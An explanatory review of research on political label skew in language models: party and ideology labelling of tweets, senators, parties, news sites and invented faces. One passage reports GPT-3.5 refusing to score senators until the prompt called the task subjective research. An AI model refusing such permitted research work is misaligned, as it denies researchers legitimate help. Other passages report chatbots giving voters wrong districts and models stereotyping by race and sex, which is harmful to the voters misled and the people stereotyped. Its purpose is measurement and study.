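Senators' tweets from 2020 were public, and news sites quoted many of them with the senators' names. GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of internet text up to 2021, which may have included some of the test tweets along with their authors' names. If so, it could have recalled the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination.

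Contamination could inflate GPT-4's accuracy and hide a skew that would be larger on new material. Suppose GPT-4 had memorized who wrote 300 of the 500 tweets and labelled all of those correctly. Its 33 errors would then all be among the other 200, where its accuracy would be 83.5%, about the same as the average expert's. An imbalance of 15 errors, which is 3 points over the whole sample, would be 7.5 points over those 200 tweets. Contamination could also create a skew if journalists quoted one party's tweets more often and the model had to guess more often about the other's.

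Törnberg ran a supplementary test on randomly chosen users whose party was not public. This guards against the model relying on a memorized party affiliation, but it loses one of the main advantages of using politicians, that anyone can check their party.

The other option is to use tweets posted after the model's training ended. For *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego collected tweets that members of Congress had posted after GPT-4's cutoff. In November 2023 they asked 597 US residents to rate 30 tweets each, 15 from each party, and averaged about 20 ratings per tweet to get a benchmark. They studied the political position of each tweet rather than its author's party, so they don't give a count of errors by party. The same tweets would work well for testing party labels, because the researchers knew who had written each one.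 But each new model has a later cutoff, so such a test soon needs new tweets.

Ordinary users' posts have the same problem. Lee and colleagues used Debate.org posts from 2007 to 2018, written long before the release of GPT-4o by users who had stated their party on the site, so the model may have seen both the posts and the users' parties in training. The developers had not disclosed the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves their results open to criticism.

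### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated Törnberg's experiment with a current model and reported errors separately for each party. Several newer studies come close, but all used models now well behind the best available, and most report only accuracy or a similar score.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reused 4,099 of Törnberg's tweets as one of 37 labelling tasks for 18 models. They tested whether researchers using the models' labels would reach the same conclusions as researchers using the correct ones. A typical question was whether tweets containing a certain word came disproportionately from one party. Across all 37 tasks, the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion on about 31% of the questions, and the smaller models on about half.

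Baumann and colleagues also found that researchers could have reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences between groups by choosing a model and prompt wording to suit the result they wanted. Researchers measuring label skew can make the same choices, so a skew that appears with one model and one prompt is weak evidence on its own.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses the largest sample, 190,491 tweets posted by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, labelled 64.4% of them correctly. Tam then trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. At one layer of the model, the probe's average scores for Republican and Democratic tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff halfway between the averages would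 label about 83% of the tweets correctly.

So the model's internal activity seems to contain much more information about party than its answers do. Tam attributes part of the difference to tweets with no partisan content, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus". Another possible cause is response bias, a tendency to favour one label. In a balanced sample with the same separation between the parties, a badly placed cutoff could label 99% of one party's tweets correctly and only 29% of the other's, for an average of 64%. The errors for each party would show whether this happened, but Tam gives only the overall accuracy. The probe also had the advantage of learning from more than 150,000 labelled tweets, and it may have used information that plays no part in the model's own answers.

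Accuracy also depends heavily on the topic. Lee and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 0.711 for GPT-4o when it labelled single texts from political debates on Debate.org. On other subjects it scored 0.619, not significantly better than the 0.612 of a classifier based on word counts. GPT-4's large lead over word-count classifiers in 2023 may therefore be due in large part to senators mostly discussing politics in an election season.

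Questions in congressional hearings are harder still to label. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) gave five open-weight models a random sample of 10,000 exchanges from hearings, with the speaker's name removed, and asked for the questioner's party. From the question alone, the models were right between 50.0% and 55.9% of the time, while always naming the larger party would have been right 52.1% of the time. Rudra and colleagues conclude that the models failed to beat this baseline, but their table shows that four of the five beat it by 2 to 4 points, which is more than chance would explain with 10,000 questions. When the models also had the witness's answer, all five beat the baseline, and the best reached 60.8%.

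The study has no count of errors by party, but its results for separate committees offer a clue. In the House oversight committee, Republicans asked 70.9% of the questions. In the Senate homeland security committee, Democrats asked 60.5%. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, was right 66.9% of the time in the first committee and only 44.1% in the second. Let r be its recall for Republicans and d its recall for Democrats, and suppose that both were the same in the two committees. Then

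0.709r + 0.291d = 0.669

0.395r + 0.605d = 0.441

which gives r ≈ 0.88 and d ≈ 0.15. On these figures Gemma answered "Republican" for most questions, whoever had asked them. The same calculation for Llama 3 70B gives 0.50 for Republicans and 0.58 for Democrats, a mild tilt the other way.

These are rough estimates, because recall surely varies somewhat between committees. Still, the pattern holds fairly well across the ten largest committees, where Gemma's accuracy tends to rise with the Republicans' share of the questions and Llama's tends to fall. The two models seem to have had opposite skews on the same material. If so, the Democratic skew of 2023 is not a general property of language models, and a skew in one kind of text may not carry over to another.

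Rudra and colleagues also trained a version of BERT on the questions. It identified the party correctly 59% of the time without speakers' names and 92% with them. Any study of politicians' words therefore has to remove names and account handles, or it will partly test whether the model recognises the politician.

### Political parties outside the United States

M. Foisy, Drouin and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check from other countries in *Ain't no party like a GPT party*. They asked GPT-4o to place 405 political parties on two scales, economic policy from left to right and social policy from liberal to conservative, changing only the party's name and country in the prompt. They compared the answers with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties.

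GPT-4o's ratings were very accurate overall, but they were closer to the experts' for left-leaning parties, for parties in Western Europe and for large parties. The last two differences look like uneven knowledge, since a model's training data will include more about large Western parties than about small ones elsewhere. The difference between left and right could have the same cause, or it could come from a political leaning. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, because a model would be less accurate about right-wing parties whether it placed them too far to the right or too near the centre.

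The experts' ratings are judgements too, so they are a weaker standard than a senator's recorded party. They are also public, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. *Mapping (A)Ideology*, a study of European parties, likewise found that scores from language models closely matched the Chapel Hill ratings. This agreement could come from broad knowledge of European politics or from familiarity with the survey. New parties that experts first rated after a model's training ended would make a better test.

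## Placing politicians by name alone

M. Foisy and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a party's name and country, so its ratings had to come from what it had learned in training. Researchers have run similar tests with the names of American politicians. Every member of Congress has a voting record, which gives them a firmer standard for comparison than experts' opinions.

Text that mentions Rand Paul often also mentions Kentucky, Republicans or government spending. A language model learns these associations in training and uses them when a prompt contains his name. For sitting senators, such associations are usually enough to produce the right party label, which leaves few errors to study. Most researchers who work with names therefore ask the harder question of where each politician stands between liberal and conservative.

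### Which of two senators is more liberal

In 2023, Wu, Nagler, Tucker and Messing asked ChatGPT to compare US senators in pairs. They might ask, for example, whether Bernie Sanders or Elizabeth Warren is more liberal. They recorded each answer as a win for one senator over many pairs (100 senators make 4,950) and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to turn the wins into scores. They made scales for gun control and abortion in the same way. Hernandes and Corsi (2024) report in *LLMs Left, right, and center* that the prompts gave the senators' parties as well as their names, so ChatGPT did not have to identify a senator's party from the name alone.

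If z is a senator's score, with higher scores for more liberal senators, the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier is equivalent to

P(i is judged more liberal than j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(zᵢ − zⱼ))).

If senator i is 1.1 ahead of senator j, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33 and the probability that i beats j is 1/1.33, or 75%, which is odds of three to one. These odds multiply, so if j is also 1.1 ahead of k, i should beat k with odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. At those scores, each senator's expected number of wins equals the actual number.

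Most of the uncertainty in such scores comes from inconsistency between pairs, as when the model ranks A above B and B above C, but C above A. The 75% does not mean that the model would change its answer one time in four if asked again. *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, by Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, used the same method on European parties with GPT-3.5 and found that the model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 99.97%.

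The distance between the two parties is also hard to interpret. If the model picks the Democrat in every mixed pair, moving the parties further apart always fits the answers slightly better, so no finite gap fits best. Bayesian versions of the method, like the one Di Leo and colleagues used, avoid this by assuming in advance that very large gaps are unlikely. The estimated distance then depends partly on that assumption, although the order of senators within each party should change very little.

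### Agreement with votes in Congress

The usual standard for these scores is DW-NOMINATE, which grew out of a method Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed to estimate legislators' positions from roll-call votes. It places legislators and bills in the same space, assumes that legislators tend to vote for the outcome closer to their own position, and finds the positions that best fit the whole voting record. On the main dimension, scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

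Wu and colleagues found that their ChatGPT scores correlated strongly with DW-NOMINATE but differed for some senators who rebelled against their party. When a left-wing senator votes with Republicans against a Democratic bill because she thinks it does not go far enough, DW-NOMINATE may treat the vote as a sign of moderation. ChatGPT's scores put senators who rebelled for such reasons at the far ends of the scale, where most observers would put them. These differences are also evidence that the model was not just reciting published DW-NOMINATE scores.

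Researchers can also ask a model for numerical scores instead of having it compare pairs of politicians. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to score every senator in the 114th Congress (2015–2017), with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right. They put all the names in one prompt so that the first scores would set the scale for the rest. They repeated this with the names in different orders, rescaled each run to the same average and spread, and averaged the results. GPT-3.5 often refused to score politicians until they added to the prompt that the task was subjective and the answers were only for research.

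The averages correlated at 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE and at 0.94 with a measure based on campaign contributions. The parties did not overlap, so a cutoff near zero would have labeled every Democrat and Republican correctly. The two senators closest to zero were Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, who both sometimes voted with the other party.

But a correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because party alone accounts for most of it. Take an evenly divided chamber where the party averages are a distance D apart and the standard deviation within each party is s. A model that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would have a correlation with the true scores of

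D / √(D² + 4s²).

If D is six times s, this comes to 0.95. The correlations within each party, 0.83 in one and 0.72 in the other, are more informative. GPT-3.5 had evidently learned a good deal about how senators differ from colleagues in their own party.

*Scaling Political Texts with ChatGPT* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) also reports a correlation of 0.97 with roll-call estimates, for senators of the 117th Congress (2021–2023), but without giving the model their names. GPT-4 rated 100 tweets by each of 97 senators from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), and the average rating became the senator's position. Unlike placement by name, this method also works for people the model has not learned about, as long as they post enough political tweets. When GPT-4 instead read all of a senator's tweets together and placed the author, the correlations within each party were 0.71 for Democrats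 and 0.66 for Republicans. The studies used different models and different Congresses, but models seem to place well-known politicians about as accurately from their names as from 100 of their tweets.

O'Hagan and Schein compared the scores GPT-3.5 gave senators' names with the scores it gave the same senators' tweets. The two sets of scores closely matched for Democrats, but for Republicans they matched only when the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning before giving a score. The tweets themselves are a more likely cause of this difference than a bias against Republicans, because an earlier method that only counts words also had more trouble placing Republicans from their tweets.

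A score based on a name measures reputation as well as conduct. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025), which applied the pairwise method to US federal agencies, makes this explicit by asking which agency "is perceived to be more liberal". Reputations can also lag behind events. Di Leo and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could detect European parties moving left or right between 1979 and 2019. The changes in its scores were mostly unrelated to the changes in established measures based on experts, manifestos or voters, although those measures often disagreed about the changes too. Name-based scores therefore call for caution when politicians have recently changed their views or their party.

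Di Leo and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 about parties that ran in elections after its training ended. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with positions taken from the parties' manifestos, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 when the sample also included earlier elections. The model therefore seems to do worse on elections it could not have read about. However, most of the parties were probably familiar from earlier campaigns, so this does not test how it handles unknown names.

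### Finding the scale inside the model

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative scale in the internal activity of three small models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models process text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Each head produces a list of numbers called its activation.

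The prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and started the answer with "In 2019," followed by the name and "said that". Kim and colleagues recorded the activations for 552 people, namely everyone who served in the 116th Congress and the president. They then trained a linear probe for each head. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction, in this case of the politician's DW-NOMINATE score:

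predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here the x's are the numbers in the activation and the θ's are the weights. The researchers fitted the weights to keep the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. They trained each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

Predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores, and averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians to remove any real pattern, the correlation fell to about 0.15. Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

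Party explains much of this result too. In an evenly divided Congress, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but put the members of each in random order would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If it also had a rank correlation of r within each party, the total would be

0.75 + 0.25r.

If the probe separated the parties perfectly, a total r of 0.87 therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.5 within parties. So the activations probably contained some information about differences within parties, but much less than the 0.87 suggests.

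The probes could also have worked by picking up DW-NOMINATE scores that the models had memorised. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the probes, without further training, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of between 0.72 and 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts place outlets on a scale from left to right. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so the probes must have detected something more general.

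A probe can predict a score from activity that has no effect on what the model writes. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the models wrote about nine issues, including immigration and gun control. They replaced the activation x of each chosen head with

x + ασθ,

where θ is the probe's list of weights, σ is the usual spread of the activations, and α sets the direction and size of the change. GPT-4o rated the political slant of the 1,134 texts. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people, drawn from both parties and from independents, on a sample of them.

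Positive values of α made the text more conservative and negative values made it more liberal. When the researchers changed at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Changing the later layers had almost no effect. The directions that the probes found in the earlier layers influence the politics of the text, though fairly weakly in Mistral and Vicuna.

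With no change to the activations, all three models wrote text that was liberal on average, which is evidence of a political leaning. The accuracy of the probes is not further evidence, because a model with an equally accurate internal scale could write from the centre or from the right. The probes are also an unreliable guide to where a model stands on its own scale. Their scores for Mistral's essays suggested a conservative skew, although GPT-4o rated the statements Mistral wrote as liberal, possibly because a probe fitted to politicians' names has a different zero point when applied to other kinds of text.

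Further training may change a model's answers more than it changes the model's internal scale. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) applied the probe from Tam's study of congressional tweets to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that tuning had left the partisan structure intact. But Zhang writes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it is still unclear what such representations contribute to a model's decisions.

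### Errors that differ by party

None of these correlations could reveal a one-sided error. If a model placed every senator 0.2 too far to the left, its correlation with DW-NOMINATE would be the same. O'Hagan and Schein's rescaling removes any such shift, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. To find this kind of error, a researcher has to put the model's scores and the true positions on the same scale and calculate the average error for each party.

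In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to score 225 members of Switzerland's lower house who served between 2015 and 2019, on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). GPT-5 received each member's name, party and parliamentary bloc, and the prompt told it not to rely only on the party or bloc. The researchers estimated each member's true position from a random sample of 1,000 votes.

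GPT-5's scores were off by 0.75 points on average. Giving every member their party's average score would have produced an average error of only 0.30. This comparison slightly favors the party averages, because they come from the true scores, while GPT-5 had to estimate where each party belonged on the scale. But the party averages also put the members in a more accurate order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 against GPT-5's 0.94. Any information GPT-5 had about individual members did not make up for its mistakes about parties. Giving GPT-5 a summary of each member's committees and other affiliations reduced its average error only to 0.72.

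GPT-5 generally placed Social Democrats too far to the right, with or without the extra information. It placed the Greens too far to the left when given that information and a few examples, but its scores for them were closer to their votes without the extra information. Yuan and colleagues ask whether the error about the Social Democrats reflects an inherent bias in language models, and leave the question open.

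A tendency to give moderate scores could explain part of it. GPT-5 gave 6.5 to a Social Democrat with a true score of 9.0, and 2.1 to a member of the right-wing Swiss People's Party with a true score of 1.7. Both errors are towards the middle, although the first is much larger. This tendency can't explain the error about the Greens, which could be due to their reputation. Observers often place the Greens to the left of the Social Democrats, but in this parliament the Greens often moved towards the centre to win allies. Reputation may also have affected GPT-5's scores for the Social Democrats. In its summary of the member with the true score of 9.0, GPT-5 called the party centre-left, a common description of social democrats that doesn't match this member's votes well.

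A political preference is a weaker explanation, because the errors about two left-wing parties went in opposite directions. Nor does a preference clearly predict the direction of error, since a model that favoured Social Democrats might place them near the centre because it treats their views as reasonable, or far to the left because it associates them with causes it favours.

Another Swiss study, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), found almost the reverse pattern of difficulty. It built simulated lawmakers from political records and compared their ratings of proposals with ratings based on the real lawmakers' speeches about the same proposals. The correlation was highest for the Social Democrats, at 0.68, and lowest for the Swiss People's Party, at 0.22. One explanation given in the paper is that conservatives' views are more varied. The two studies are not directly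 comparable, because the simulated lawmakers were built from much more information than a name. But the Social Democrats were the hardest party to place in the other study and the easiest in this one, so a party's error rate depends on the task and can't be read as a measure of the model's leaning.

The same analysis would be easy to run on Congress, which has two parties and public ideology scores for every member. It should compare Democrats and Republicans who are equally far from the centre, because a tendency to give moderate scores causes the largest errors for the most extreme members. If the model placed one party's members accurately and the other's too far from the centre, that tendency could not explain the difference. The researcher would still need to rule out the members' reputations and the model's uneven knowledge of them before attributing the difference to a political preference.

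### Candidates few people have heard of

Senators are the easiest politicians for a model to place, since so much has been written about them. Hernandes and Corsi's study of news websites gives some idea of how models handle obscure names. They gave GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 sites and asked it to rate each on a seven-level scale from far left to far right, or decline. It declined for about two-thirds of the sites, and more often for unpopular ones. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 overall with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that reviews news sources, but only 0.64 for the least popular quarter of sites.

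GPT-4's ratings were also slightly further left than the organisation's, by 0.08 of a level on average. The sample had more right-wing than left-wing sites, so if GPT-4 rated extreme sites one level closer to the centre, its average error would be to the left even if it had no left-wing leaning. As with the Swiss parties, calculating the error separately for left-wing and right-wing sites would help distinguish the two explanations.

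No published test from 2026 appears to have counted how often chatbots give the wrong party for little-known American candidates. The closest is a *Washington Post* investigation from before the midterm elections, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). Schaul and Duncan had six popular chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots didn't name the voter's congressional district in 48% of the guides, and when they did, the district was wrong 22% of the time. About 11% of all the guides therefore named the wrong district and could direct voters to candidates who were not on their ballot.

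Some guides also gave the wrong office. For an address in Wyoming, Claude listed Curt Meier as the Republican candidate for the US Senate and Ana Cordova as the Democrat, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. The investigation reported errors in the offices but not in the party labels, so a chatbot may give a candidate a plausible party even when it has the race wrong.

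Other tests from the same election season are broader, so their results can't be turned into an error rate for party labels. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. States United's *AI and Elections*, which included questions about who was running for office, found the answers of ChatGPT and Google AI incomplete and inconsistent, though their accuracy was improving.

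These chatbots also search the web, so their mistakes may not come from the model's stored knowledge. Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to voter-guide websites that AI tools had apparently helped to write. ChatGPT repeated a wrong district for a Georgia county from a small site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". If a site like that listed a Republican as a Democrat, a chatbot could copy the label, and the error would not be evidence of the model's leaning.

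A proper test would take candidates and their parties from official state lists, turn off web search, and allow the answer "can't tell". State legislative races would suit this test because they have thousands of candidates, from local celebrities to people with almost no press coverage. Researchers could report recall for each party at each level of coverage. The least-known candidates would be the most revealing, because the model could label them only from a prior or from what the name suggests about the person.

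## Labelling candidates when nothing political is shown

If a model has no information about a candidate's politics, any label it gives must come from its expectations. Researchers can create this situation by inventing candidates and leaving everything political out of the description. Invented candidates have no real party to compare the labels with, so researchers can't calculate label skew. But they can change one detail, such as the candidate's face, and see whether the labels change.

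### One advertisement, forty faces

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models*, showed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, campaign advertisements that differed only in the face shown. The text asked for the reader's endorsement, promised a free window sticker in return and said that people could vote today. The faces were computer-generated images of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, which people had rated for how typical they looked of their race. The researchers used the five most typical and five least typical faces from each group, 40 in all.

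Four prompts asked the model to place the candidate on a five-step scale from very conservative to very liberal. One asked the question directly, and another asked for a caption of at least four sentences that ended with the candidate's politics. The other two set the same tasks but told the model to imagine that it was the person in the picture. Each prompt ran 50 times per face, which makes 8,000 answers. The researchers discarded 174 answers that didn't follow the instructions and 20 that fitted none of the five labels. The other 7,806 divide as follows:

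| Candidates | Liberal or very liberal | Moderate | Conservative or very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| White | 30.2% | 66.9% | 2.9% |
| Women | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| Men | 31.3% | 65.9% | 2.7% |
| All | 44.5% | 54.0% | 1.4% |

(The paper gives the number of plain "liberal" answers as 1,992, but its percentages and its counts for each race and sex all point to 1,922.)

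Only 113 answers were conservative or very conservative. All of them were about White candidates, and 106 were about White men. On a scale from −2 (very conservative) to 2 (very liberal), White men averaged 0.18, White women 0.64, Black men 0.67 and Black women 1.03. Black women scored 0.85 above White men, slightly less than the 0.95 you get by adding the gaps for White women (0.46) and Black men (0.49). So there is no sign of an extra stereotype that applies only to Black women.

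Lee, Montgomery and Lai also expected the model to rate more typical Black faces as more liberal and more typical White faces as more conservative, but they found no such pattern. The estimate was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 0.17, so the true value could be about a third of a point in either direction. That is not much smaller than the 0.44 difference between Black and White candidates, so the result is weak evidence against an effect. Repeating the question about the same 40 faces does little to narrow the range.

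The experiment measured ideology, and GPT-4o mini never had to answer "Democrat" or "Republican", so the results don't show how often it would have called these candidates Democrats. If liberals are counted as Democrats and conservatives as Republicans, the Democratic share is 97% when moderates are dropped, 72% when they are divided equally, and 44.5% when they are all counted as Republicans.

### Separating the explanations

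Part of the pattern could come from real differences between groups. Nearly all Black members of Congress and most of the women are Democrats, so race and sex are useful clues to a politician's party. In *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images* (2019), 50 people guessed the party of the politician in each of 272 Facebook photographs. They too relied heavily on race and gender, and the majority guess was right 61% of the time. Many of the photographs contained other clues, such as a rainbow symbol, so a face alone probably reveals less.

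Real differences between the groups could explain why Black women scored highest and White men lowest, but not why White men scored slightly liberal on average. White men mostly vote Republican, yet only about 5% of the answers about them were conservative. These differences also don't explain why none of the 3,919 answers about Black candidates was conservative, since many Black Democrats describe themselves as moderate or conservative.

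That complete absence looks like an exaggerated stereotype, although a reasonable guess can produce equally one-sided labels. But White men are usually stereotyped as conservative, which should have pushed their average below zero. Something else must have moved the answers in a liberal direction for every group.

One possible explanation is the friendly wording of the advertisement. Another is a liberal default, meaning that the model assumes people are liberal unless it has reason to think otherwise. Both would affect all the faces alike, so comparing faces can't distinguish between them. Comparing differently worded advertisements would, but Lee, Montgomery and Lai used only one.

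The four prompts provide some indirect evidence. Captions scored 0.29 higher than direct answers. One published caption praised the candidate's inclusive message and engagement with the community, then cited these qualities as signs of a liberal, although the advertisement mentioned neither inclusion nor community. The model had added the upbeat language itself, which then influenced its label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the direct answers also leaned liberal, averaging 0.48.

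Having the model answer as the candidate, rather than describe the candidate, had a larger effect than the candidate's race or sex. It raised the average from 0.29 to 0.94. The faces and the advertisement were the same in both cases, so neither real group differences nor the advertisement's wording explains the rise. The model may express its usual political positions when it writes as "I", which would be evidence of a political leaning.

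A change in tone could also explain some of the rise. A language model sorted the written answers into the five labels. It labelled a candidate who "leans towards" liberal views as liberal, and one "firmly rooted" in liberal values as very liberal. Someone speaking for their own campaign tends to sound more emphatic, which would raise the score even if no candidate changed sides. Counting each prompt's answers as just liberal, moderate or conservative would show how much of the rise remains when strength is ignored.

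### Inventing the whole person

GPT-4o mini's answers were even more one-sided when it invented the whole person. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to write profiles that included a person's politics, religion and occupation. The prompt gave the person's sex, race or generation, either directly or through a name such as Jose. GPT-4o mini described 499 of the 500 people with men's names as liberal, and all 500 of those with women's names.

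Because the model gives nearly everyone the same label, its labels would not show a stereotype even if it had one. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the lack of variation between races as a sign that the model treats them equally. In the advertisement experiment, where the same model often answered "moderate", race and sex made a clear difference.

Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, had a weaker liberal default and much stronger stereotypes. When the prompt stated the person's sex, it made 70% of men and 18% of women conservative. When the prompt stated race, it made 60% of White people, 2% of Asian people and no Black people conservative. A strong enough cue could also override the liberal default in two of the other models. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made at least 92% of people liberal when the prompt gave only sex or race, but when it described a Baby Boomer,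 Llama made all 50 people conservative and Claude made 90% conservative.

GPT-4o mini assigned Judaism to 80% of the people whose names were meant to sound White, and Islam to 46% of those whose names were meant to sound Black. The names evidently suggested a religion as well as a race, and either could have affected the political label.

A liberal default may also depend on the age and location a model assumes. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models generated profiles of people from personality test answers alone. The people in these profiles were on average 28 to 32 years old and lived mostly in major US urban areas. Young city dwellers lean Democratic, so "liberal" is a sensible guess for them. If this explains the default, the model's error is assuming that too many people are young city dwellers.

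For *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 people per state from census data. They kept each person's age, sex, race and state fixed while models added progressively more detail, from an income and occupation to a full written portrait. Models then simulated how these people would vote in the 2024 presidential election. The simulated vote was closest to the real one when the models had only the census facts. It became more Democratic as the models wrote more detail, until every state voted Democratic in a simulation with Llama 3.1 70B.

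Longer portraits were also more positive, with words such as "proud", "family" and "community". Li and colleagues think this tone partly explains the skewed votes, much as the upbeat captions may have raised the scores of the advertised candidates, but they did not test the idea by rewriting the portraits in a flatter tone. A simpler possible cause is that one version asked the model to fill in each person's political affiliation. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right instead of drifting left.

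Other simulations have skewed Democratic without any invented portraits. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024), simulated voters described only by their demographics leaned too far towards the Democrats, even in Alabama and South Carolina. Adding information about the election year partly corrected this. Extra detail can therefore reduce the skew when it is real information about the election, or increase it when the model has made it up.

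The skew also appears in some newer models. *General Decision Models* (2026) used models built to output choices directly to simulate voters choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. It presented the names in both orders for each voter, and every run overestimated the Democratic share. These are simulated votes rather than party labels, but a model that overestimates the number of Harris voters might well overestimate the number of Democrats among unfamiliar candidates.

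### Exaggeration in both directions

A model can misjudge where the parties stand without favouring either. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Joeung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a survey that asks people to place themselves and then each party on a scale, usually from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative). Six models were asked to place the parties, and the researchers compared their answers with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves. The models generally put Republicans too far right and Democrats too far left, as people also did to a smaller degree.

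The researchers describe the exaggeration with a number γ. Rearranged slightly, their formula is

predicted position = true position + γ × (true position − other party's true position).

The prediction is accurate when γ is zero. If Republicans actually average 5 on some issue and Democrats 3, the human guessers' average γ of 0.44 would put the parties at 5.88 and 2.12. GPT-4's average of 0.89 would put them at 6.78 and 1.22, widening the gap from 2 points to more than 5 but leaving the midpoint at 4.

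It helps to split the errors into two parts. Let r be the error about Republicans and d the error about Democrats, with positive numbers for errors to the right:

shift = (r + d)/2

stretch = (r − d)/2

In the GPT-4 example, r is 1.78 and d is −1.78, so the shift is zero and the stretch is 1.78. A model that placed both parties one point too far left would have a shift of −1 and no stretch. Stretch makes a model overconfident about who belongs to which party. If the errors are symmetrical, stretch gives neither party extra labels in a balanced sample. A shift is one-sided, but it too could come from a mistake rather than a preference.

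On a second measure, which relates each party's error to how distinctive its supporters' answers are, all six models exaggerated the Democrats' positions more than the Republicans'. But the results varied so much between questions that this difference could be due to chance. Contrary to the general pattern of exaggeration, Llama 3 8B tended to understate the differences between the parties on a separate questionnaire about moral values.

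Larger and newer models exaggerate too. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had two Claude and two Llama models answer survey questions as people with given demographics and political views. Political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The most capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

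In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 14 policy questions. The gap between its simulated Democrats and Republicans was 2.23 times the gap between real ones, while the spread of opinion within each party was only 0.41 times the real spread. If the real parties' averages on a question were one within-party standard deviation apart and opinions followed bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages would correctly identify the party of 69% of real respondents. In the simulation, the averages would be 2.23/0.41, or about 5.4, standard deviations apart, and the same method would correctly identify the party of more than 99%. A model that labelled people based on these simulated distributions would treat a single opinion as nearly conclusive evidence of someone's party.

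People don't always judge partisans' views more accurately than models do. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a Democratic and a Republican chatbot both expressed more extreme environmental views than the voters they represented. The Republican bot still reflected Republicans' views much more accurately than Democrats' beliefs about Republicans did.

### Demographic cues in newer models

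GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and its results can't be generalized to current models. Lee, Montgomery and Lai could not easily compare it with Claude or Gemini because both refused to respond to images of faces at the time. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the advertisement experiment with a 2026 model.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from labels other than party. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on pairs of short biographies that differed only in the person's name. Most of the average differences in labels were no more than a few percentage points. For example, 18 of the 19 models called people with Black names aggressive more often, but the average difference was 1.2 points. Dialect mattered far more. The models judged texts in African American Vernacular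 English to be professional in tone 77 points less often than the same texts in standard English.

Törnberg did not ask the models for party or ideology, but the same method would work for both. Demographic effects may not always follow stereotypes. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, possibly because developers had trained them to avoid racial discrimination in hiring. Similar training could have weakened or reversed the effect of race on political labels since 2024.

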